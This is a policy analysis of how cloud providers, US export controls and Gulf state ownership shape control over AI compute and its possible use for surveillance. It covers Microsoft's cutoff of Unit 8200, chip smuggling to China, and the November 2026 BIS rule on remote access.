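Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 are the most detailed public example of a cloud company confronting a government over surveillance. They began in 2021, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager* (2026), Nadella agreed to provide a separate area of Azure for "sensitive workloads". Microsoft says no one told Nadella that the unit meant to store civilian calls.

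Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in the unit, then worked directly with it so that it could use the cloud from its own bases. Yet Microsoft's headquarters apparently did not know what the unit was doing until August 2025, when The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation that drew on leaked documents and 11 sources. Microsoft's later inquiry found that managers at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026.

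In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by an Israeli military unit after finding a breach of its terms of service, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT*. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* adds that Microsoft did not look at the customer's data. It relied on business records and internal correspondence, which can show who bought which services and what they told Microsoft's staff. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to the Israeli military.

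It is uncertain how much the refusal achieved. According to *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, on the Greek site Reporter.gr, Israel moved the data out of the European Union soon after the August reports and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If the unit carried on there, Microsoft's decision caused it expense and embarrassment but did not end the surveillance.

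Providers may also prefer not to check how governments use their services. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement more than tripled its data on Microsoft's Azure cloud to 1,400 terabytes in the six months to January 2026, according to leaked documents described in PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire*. Microsoft said it did not believe the agency was engaged in mass surveillance of civilians. The worker-led campaign No Azure for Apartheid says Microsoft also told campaigners that it could not see what kind of data the agency was storing.

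Renting is therefore a weak safeguard, and it failed for more than three years in the Israeli case. It mostly disappears when a government runs the same system on its own machines. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. If Israel had used its own servers, Microsoft would have had no subscription to cancel, and fewer of its employees would have known enough to leak anything. The work would also have been beyond the reach of European law. The Dutch and Irish servers exposed Microsoft to EU data protection rules, and Ireland's regulator received a formal complaint.

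In the Gulf, the state may own the cloud company. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN, so an employee who refused the interior ministry would be refusing the state that owns their employer. Toukan notes that Gulf governments mostly regulate AI through non-binding strategies and guidelines, which would give such an employee little to appeal to.

State ownership does not mean that the security services use every chip. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in HUMAIN's latest expansion are for an unnamed American customer. Qatar won approval for 300,000 chips in November 2026. Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* reports that up to 200,000 of them will go into American-owned data centres. The rest, at least 100,000, are for Qatar's state-owned AI company. Even 100,000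 chips is almost three times what either G42 or HUMAIN could buy under the 2025 licences. It is also more than ten times what the estimate above allows for investigating every resident of a country of 10 million, and Qatar has only about three million residents.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be records of who uses the chips. If a national cluster's allocation log showed security agencies using thousands of chips for long periods, it would be hard to argue that a rented rack would have been enough. If their share was small, or much of it stood idle, the case for withholding chips to protect residents would be much weaker. Evidence that the agencies were short of computing power before they had the cluster would also help, such as a complaint about untranscribed recordings in a police budget or a tender that limits searches to a few thousand suspects.

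Researchers could also adapt the method that Beraja and colleagues used in China. Chips are reaching the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at different times, so a study could compare each country before and after its main deliveries with similar countries that received none. Arrests of ordinary people for private messages or anonymous posts would be a better measure than arrests of well-known activists, whom these governments already knew to watch. Finding those ordinary people at scale takes more processing. The count could still mislead, because people who know that a machine reads everything may stop writing anything that could get them arrested.

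Finding out what happened to Unit 8200 after Microsoft refused it service would also help show how much a provider's refusal constrains a government. If the unit had the same system running elsewhere within weeks, refusal is a weak constraint, and a state that owns its machines gains little by escaping it. If the unit lost months of work or had to collect fewer calls, refusal is a real constraint, and each government that moves its surveillance onto its own chips removes that constraint.

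## Who controls the machines once they are installed

Supporters of American supply argue that a government's dependence on American companies gives outsiders a lasting say in how it uses its data centres.

The argument conflates several different powers: deciding whether the owner can buy more chips, running the data centre from day to day and holding the passwords, choosing the customers, withdrawing the AI models, and controlling the building, including its electricity and the police at the gate. In the UAE, the US government controls the supply of chips, American and Emirati companies share control of the operation, the customers and the models, and the Emirati state controls the building. Iran showed in March 2026 that an enemy can deprive all of them of part of a data centre.

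### Permission to buy more chips

In November 2025 the US government allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Eight months later the UAE moved well ahead of Saudi Arabia.

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) put the UAE in Country Group A:5, the export category for close US allies, from 10 July. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States and its efforts to control sensitive trade. BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except for a list of exempt buyers. Washington therefore kept some control over compute, although Just Security concluded that it had given that control up.

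| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced chips? | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, for use in the UAE | No | No end date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications "favorably" | Depends on each licence |
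| Humain | Yes | BIS can revoke the licence |

The top row matters for surveillance because a police ministry that wanted its own cluster would no longer have to ask BIS for a licence. Emirati ministries and armed forces can buy chips without a licence or a deadline, while the permission for G42, a company with American partners and a Microsoft executive on its board, expires. The exemption for the ministries does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, and some restrictions on weapons uses and blacklisted users still apply to everyone.

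G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption after 6 April 2027 by becoming American companies, or they can apply to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming American involves. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told the business news outlet EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing shareholders. Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep its current status and not restructure. An application would go to the commerce secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps to review export licences, has no stated role.

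BIS revised this arrangement in November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies renting computing time abroad. For the most powerful chips, the July system had relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration. BIS did not enforce that requirement for most countries but had announced that it would keep enforcing it in the UAE. The November rule repealed the requirement, which without a replacement might have given the UAE unrestricted access to those chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that BIS wrote a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities.

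The November rule changed little in practice for Emirati buyers, but it gave the July conditions a firmer legal basis. The UAE is in the same category as the allies but, unlike them, still needs a licence for any buyer not on the list of preapproved entities. Those entities are presumably the ones BIS named in July and, if so, the April deadline for G42 and Core42 still applies.

Humain's position is weaker. BIS can revoke its licence for a particular product or user, and Park says it "may be ephemeral". Park attributes the difference partly to military ties, because the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status only India shares. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling, and it is unclear whether Humain has anything similar. Links to China do not distinguish Saudi Arabia from the UAE very well, because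 Huawei has run a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

A country's status is only somewhat harder to withdraw than a company's licence. BIS changed the UAE's status without a public comment period, and export law would let it reverse the change the same way. But that would mean publicly demoting an ally, which is harder than declining to renew one company's licence.

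### Would Washington refuse?

The power to refuse chips influences a buyer only if the buyer believes someone might use it. One reason to doubt that anyone would use it against Abu Dhabi is that the president's family has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the emirate.

Representatives of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. They bought the stake through an Emirati company, Aryam Investment 1, and Phenomenal World dates the purchase to shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. MGX later used World Liberty's digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Binance received that money, but the issuer of a digital dollar usually earns interest on the real dollars behind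 it. At 4 per cent, the interest would be $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

After BIS promised MGX a favourable review, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Before the November midterm elections, other Democrats said they would investigate the chip approvals if they won Congress.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the 49 per cent stake in January 2026. World Liberty told the newspaper that neither Trump nor the envoy Steve Witkoff had been involved in the deal, and that the deal gave the investors no influence over government policy. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

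These denials don't settle the matter, because an investment can buy goodwill even if nobody mentions chips. The timing doesn't settle it either, because American policy was already moving towards the UAE under President Biden, whose officials encouraged Microsoft's investment in G42. Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 without any known stake in World Liberty. This is only weak evidence that the stake made no difference, because Saudi investors have their own business ties to the Trump family.

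Investment ties are another reason to doubt that Washington would refuse. The UAE has promised to match its own AI projects with investments in American ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) mentioned this commitment when it announced the July rule. Mohammed Soliman told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf are now locked in to each other, and that a complete reversal is hard to imagine even if Democrats control Congress.

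Gulf rulers appear to want American companies to depend on computing in the Gulf. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, traces the idea to 2019, when Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities and the United States did not respond. The rulers concluded that oil no longer guaranteed American protection. Dependence on Gulf computing would give the United States a new reason to defend the region, and a reason not to cut off its supply of chips.

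### Who runs the data centre

Stargate UAE is the clearest case of American companies running machines in the Emirates. G42 is building the one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). Under the plan the companies announced in May 2025, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster, so an Emirati ministry that wanted to use its chips would have to ask one of them or take the site by force.

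G42 says that its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of compliance rules that it designed and the US government approved, will govern how it uses American chips in its own machines. Even if these rules are strict, a company that answers to the national security adviser is not an independent check on the Emirati state. BIS offered stronger terms in 2024, when it gave data centres a general authorisation to receive chips if they disclosed their current and potential customers and accepted on-site inspections by American officials, as Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reported. BIS abolished that authorisation in November 2026.

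Microsoft obtained different assurances when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. G42 agreed to use American technology and told members of Congress that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed what Microsoft described as a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI, worked out with the US and UAE governments.

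The assurances changed G42's behaviour, which is the best evidence that dependence on American suppliers can give outsiders some control. Zalayat writes that the United States discovered in 2022 that technology G42 had passed to Huawei was helping China improve its missiles. Under American pressure, G42 broke with Huawei to keep its access to American systems. In 2025 Washington went further and required both the UAE and Saudi Arabia to keep their Blackwell chips physically separate from any system that uses Huawei equipment.

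But the promises bound only G42, and the Emirati state has other companies. When G42 gave up its shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, they went to Lunate, an investment firm also under Sheikh Tahnoon. The UAE also kept working with China on mobile networks and drones.

It is hard to tell whether any of the assurances protect Emirati residents. Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" to ship chips to the UAE, but people familiar with the later G42 and Humain approvals would not describe the security terms, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. The publicly known terms concern China. A seat on the board would let Smith object if the security services wanted to use G42's machines against dissidents, provided someone told the board. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both AI and intelligence, and Emirati intelligence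 has previously used a popular Emirati messaging app as cover for government spying.

### Who can use it

Since November 2026 the US government has claimed some control over a foreign data centre's customers as well as its suppliers. If a data centre starts renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs American permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a change of use can therefore make chips that are already installed subject to a new requirement.

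The United States has no inspectors who can enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi and disconnect a customer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the penalty for a data centre that keeps serving restricted customers without permission is "future export restrictions". US control over who uses the machines therefore depends on control over new chips, and will work best on owners who plan to expand.

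A court might also strike down the restriction on remote access. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider does not ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had been asking Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that the agency doubted its existing powers were enough.

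These controls are aimed at foreigners whom the United States distrusts, such as Chinese companies. An Emirati police force would need no new permission to rent computing time from G42.

### Who can withdraw the models

Cutting off access to a commercial model is easier than taking back a chip. OpenAI can stop serving ChatGPT to a customer within minutes, and the Fable episode in June 2026 showed that the US government can force a developer to do something similar.

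Zalayat reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have built their own open-source language models so that no foreign supplier controls the code or its operation. They can also fall back on foreign open-weight models. Phenomenal World reports that OpenAI already offers its most advanced open-weight models from data centres in Saudi Arabia.

Hosting a closed model in the Gulf creates the opposite problem, because its developer must keep the weights secret from whoever controls the building. xAI plans to train its proprietary models in Saudi Arabia. Encryption and guards would make theft harder, but an operator in Riyadh has less protection from the local security services than one in Texas, which could go to court. Zalayat thinks fears about how Gulf governments might use models and data could deter some companies from storing their most sensitive weights there.

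### Who controls the building

The host state has the most direct power over a data centre. It controls the land, the electricity and the visas of the foreign engineers, and it can send in soldiers. An American company can lock its accounts before it leaves, but it can't quickly ship hundreds of thousands of chips home.

A state's control over the machines depends on its ability to defend them from air attack. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, attacks hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, which they accused of having "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". True or not, the same accusation could be made against almost any large American data centre in the Gulf, because outsiders cannot see what a cloud company's customers are doing.

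Cloud companies divide each region into zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. The attacks in the UAE damaged two zones. Customers with copies in another country could carry on, but in September, six months after the attacks, AWS said it could not restore access to data and resources that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. No export control officer or software company was involved in this loss.

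Governments that keep all their computing at home are especially exposed. Jesse Marks, who runs the advisory firm Rihla Research, told EnterpriseAM that Amazon can move its customers' work to data centres elsewhere, while a state with a separate system may have nowhere to send it. One remedy is a "digital embassy", a set of servers abroad that stays under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. Marks thinks many countries would be reluctant to host machines they cannot inspect, and the Gulf states would also worry, because whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs there.

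Protecting records from bombs conflicts with protecting them from foreign governments. A ministry that keeps copies of its records in Europe will still have them after a missile strike, but a European government then has some control over them.

The war has not stopped construction. The Middle East had about one gigawatt of data centre capacity, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL that EnterpriseAM cites. Owners are spending between $5 million and $20 million on fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, which would not stop a drone. Soliman argues that Ukraine has shown how to build computing infrastructure while under attack, but Ukraine did not try to put five gigawatts on one campus, as Abu Dhabi plans to. American officials can keep track of one huge site more easily than fifty small ones, but Iran can also find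 it more easily.

### What a cut-off would stop

Most of the powers Americans hold would stop much less than a whole data centre, although people who call American supply a "kill switch" usually imagine a complete shutdown. Bombing the building or cutting its power could cause one.

| Event | What stops at once | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refuses new chips | Deliveries and expansion | All the installed chips, until they wear out |
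| The American operator leaves | Its maintenance, updates and remote administration | The machines, if local engineers can take over |
| BIS bars a customer | Lawful service to that customer | All other work, including the host government's |
| A developer withdraws its model | Services that use the developer's closed model | Open-weight and locally built models |
| An enemy destroys the building, or the host cuts the power | Everything on the site | Only work that has a copy elsewhere |

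Washington could combine several of these measures, and losing the operator would probably hurt most in the first few weeks. An American cloud system depends on its operator's software to assign jobs to machines, check passwords and fix faults. Local engineers might have to wipe the machines and install open-source software instead. The Gulf states are short of people who can do this. Zalayat describes an acute shortage of skilled staff and a reliance on imported experts, who might leave in a crisis.

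The chips would still work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products contain no kill switch, and the US government has not usually tried to control chips after delivery. In May 2026 it announced that it would enforce licence requirements on Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, some of which may have received advanced chips during the previous year. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the new guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips or suppliers to stop servicing them.

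How much a ban on new chips would hurt depends on what the owner wants to do. Chips last about three to five years, so most of those in Abu Dhabi's government cloud should run until some time between 2029 and 2031. But if the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, the cloud's share would fall from 0.06 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent in two years. A ban would almost immediately hurt an Emirati company that was trying to compete with OpenAI.

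A police force would not, because the number of phone calls in the country doesn't triple every year. On the earlier estimates, the cloud could lose 97 per cent of its computing power and still transcribe and analyse a million calls an hour. It could no longer run an AI agent to investigate every resident once roughly a quarter of the chips had failed, unless more efficient models needed fewer chips by then.

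## Whether export controls keep compute from barred users

American control over the supply of chips achieves little if barred buyers can get the same computing power elsewhere. Chinese companies have done so by using chips smuggled into China in breach of American law and by renting time on chips in other countries, which much of the industry believed was legal until November 2026.

### Counting smuggled chips

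Customs records don't show smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch thinks the true total is probably higher. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

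The part of the estimate above 300,000 depends on a judgement about how much investigators miss. The true figure could also be below 300,000, because an indictment is only an accusation and a journalist's sources can be wrong.

CNAS (2025) had earlier used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would then have supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year. Ranges this wide support little more than the claim that smuggling is substantial.

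The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records, mentioned earlier, is useful evidence because it does not depend on anyone getting caught. At an illustrative price of $40,000 each, it would represent about 80,000 H100-equivalents from one country. This is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands but does not confirm it.

*5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip trafficking, describes two criminal cases from California. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026 the owner of a server business, Earthmade Computer, was under arrest on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone the same way, with false paperwork about the final customer. In both cases investigators reconstructed the route from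 shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

Neither case involves a national AI data centre. The loss of several thousand chips from a flagship state campus would be easy to notice, and smugglers seem able to get chips through freight companies and fake customers instead. But a government that wanted to pass chips to barred users could refuse to let inspectors in, which would be much harder for a freight company to do.

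Epoch's median estimate of the compute that has reached China despite export controls equals only about 4 per cent of the global stock of AI compute, but it is large relative to China's own supply. The controls have therefore failed to keep American chips out of China, though they may still have kept its supply well below what Chinese companies would have bought openly.

### The Megaspeed investigation

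The best-known unresolved case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* cites trade records in which Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of AI equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Megaspeed's LinkedIn profile lists two to ten employees.

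The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month. If these dates are right, the sister company was still buying Nvidia-based equipment eight months later. This may be because other firms build and resell servers containing Nvidia's chips, so a ban on Nvidia's own sales does not stop every delivery.

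Both companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. In November 2026 Nvidia called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more cautious before a Senate committee on 3 December. He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said Nvidia had complied with export law, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he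 said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and had stopped selling to the company after some inspections of shipments were blocked. The Justice Department is also investigating.

Inspectors who see only some shipments cannot rule out that others were diverted. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable census could reveal whether any chips are missing, but it could not settle a separate allegation, described in Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy*, that Megaspeed rented computing capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba. Engineers in China could use the chips remotely while the hardware stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed also rejects Bloomberg's reporting on this allegation.

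### Renting from the neighbours

Barred companies can get the same computing power by smuggling chips or renting them, but outsiders have more control over rented chips. American officials have little hope of recovering a chip that has been smuggled to Shenzhen, and the Chinese army may be using it. A chip rented in Malaysia stays with its owner, who can keep records of the contract and close the customer's account. If American officials object to the owner's conduct, they can cut off its access to new chips.

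The export rules made renting attractive. As BIS tightened controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Developers were building data centres there to supply Chinese customers remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the easiest route for restricted companies. Any count of China's compute now has to specify whether it includes rented machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips inside the country and those abroad that Chinese users can access.

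Chinese customers who rented computing power and their providers had good reasons to think the rentals were legal. For nearly twenty years BIS had not treated cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" based in China, but the restriction did not expressly mention rental. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill has not become law.

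### A cap for each country

BIS had already tried to limit supply to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office in January 2025, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination.

Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips without limit. BIS would by default refuse sales to Macau and to countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country was in a middle group and had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could increase its allocation to up to double that amount in return for security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Customers could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large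 cloud companies could get approval to build data centres around the world if they kept at least three-quarters of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The country groups did not track political freedom, since Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) lists the grounds for deciding an application: the sensitivity of the destination and the user, the amount of computing power, and the security the recipient promised.

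Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The national caps never applied, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling.

### The rule of November 2026

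On 19 November 2026 BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with controls on three routes to computing power: rental, smuggling, and the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips in foreign factories. On the third route, BIS narrowed the ways a factory could treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled.

The controls on rental cover customers with a headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the centre gives, or will give, such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case.

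With the 8-bit speed that Nvidia advertises, an H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96, or 758 H100s.

Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would also exceed the threshold. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of about this size could train a model like South Korea's in roughly 90 days. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

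This rule applies in every country except the United States, because a chip that stays there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent a data centre in the United States without breaching the rule. According to WilmerHale, the rule does apply to an American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia.

BIS counts data centres that share work and data as a single system, even if they are in different cities and linked only by software. Without this rule, an operator could split a Chinese customer's chips between two buildings and stay below the threshold in each.

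BIS also expects a seller to obtain its data-centre customer's own checks on who rents there and who owns or controls those renters. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. The checks also cover indirect service. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a local company may fall under the rule if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

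If a data centre starts renting this much computing power to restricted companies after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, which needs permission even though nobody has moved them. Data centres that were already providing this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees and which BIS considers a smaller security threat. The computing power must serve no other purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or code do not qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exemption by requiring existing recommender services to get a licence after 90 days. The exemption is also hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

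### Five more countries

A separate requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Most advanced chips sent to these countries, or transferred within them, now need a licence whatever their intended use.

Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month's transactions by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will show BIS where American companies say they are sending chips, but not how the chips are used after they arrive.

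Bureau of Industry and Security officials also intend to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The bureau could respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. This gives host governments a reason to police their own data centres. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

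### Two sites and three customers

Suppose a government outside the embargoed countries and the five newly listed ones backs a data centre with 2,450 H100s. The chips are at two linked sites, and three customers use them.

| Customer | Site 1 | Site 2 | Total TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's interior ministry | 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s | 25.3 million | No |
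| Subsidiary of a Chinese retailer | 300 H100s | 150 H100s | 7.1 million | Yes |
| Local start-up training models for a Chinese company | 100 H100s | 300 H100s | 6.3 million | Yes |

The two customers with Chinese connections use 400 chips at the first site and 450 at the second, so neither site exceeds the threshold alone. Because the sites are linked, BIS would count all 850 chips:

850 × 15,832 ≈ 13.5 million TPP.

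A supplier who knew this would need a licence for the next shipment. If the arrangement began before the rule, the data centre would need a licence by February to continue it.

That result assumes BIS adds up the access of unrelated customers. WilmerHale describes the threshold as the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests a single total, while Katten advises operators to track the amount for each customer group. If BIS counted the groups separately, both would be well below 12 million and nobody would need a licence. A cautious operator would add them together until BIS clarifies this.

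The retailer could also change the outcome by using its chips only to recommend products. If the supplier reported this and BIS accepted the exemption, only the start-up's 6.3 million TPP would count.

Otherwise, the simplest solution would be to take 93 chips from the Chinese customers, leaving them 757. The operator could give all 93 to the interior ministry, which already uses more than twice the threshold. The ministry's use does not count towards it, whether the ministry is processing passport applications or searching the messages of everyone who attended a demonstration.

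A Chinese company could also avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work for running many copies of a finished model. BIS can order individual suppliers to apply for licences below the threshold, but it would first have to detect the arrangement.

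### Human rights in export law

The November rule is designed to stop diversion and remote use by foreign rivals. For the five newly listed countries, BIS considers American security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces export controls and how far it cooperates with BIS. The results have little to do with domestic oversight. A Brazilian ministry needs a licence for advanced chips and an Emirati one does not, although Freedom House rates Brazil as far freer. The risk of smuggling may justify the difference, but it does not protect Emirati dissidents.

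The list of embargoed countries reflects some earlier human-rights decisions. The United States suspended arms sales to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and restricted arms sales to Nicaragua in 2024 partly because of that government's attacks on civil society. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia are major buyers of American weapons, so a list based on arms embargoes does not include them.

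American law would let BIS go further. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists protecting human rights among the aims of export policy. In October 2020 BIS extended a human-rights test, previously used mainly for police equipment, to almost all licence applications. Officials are supposed to consider whether the recipient might use the goods for abuses, including censorship and surveillance. The test applies to AI chips whenever an exporter needs a licence for them.

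In July 2026, BIS let Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without a licence. This exemption also removed the application in which an official would have had to consider the agencies' record. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN still needs a licence, so an official can at least consider its record.

BIS has used human rights as a reason to withhold AI technology from China. In October 2019, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, it put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts sales to named buyers. The 28 included regional police bureaus and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, which lost unrestricted access to American chips. BIS also cited human rights abuses when it introduced its controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022.

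These precedents all concern a country that Washington also regards as its main rival. No published decision appears to refuse AI chips to a friendly government because of how it treats its own people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps licence applications confidential, so an unpublished refusal is possible. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) presents the authorisation for foreign data centres, since abolished, as a way to encourage the "responsible use" of advanced chips, but the threat it describes comes from foreign adversaries.

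The Xinjiang listings suggest an alternative to restricting a whole country. BIS could restrict a particular interior ministry or intelligence agency without restricting hospitals and universities. It would also have to restrict the rental of compute, as it now does for Chinese companies, or the ministry could rent from a state-owned cloud company.

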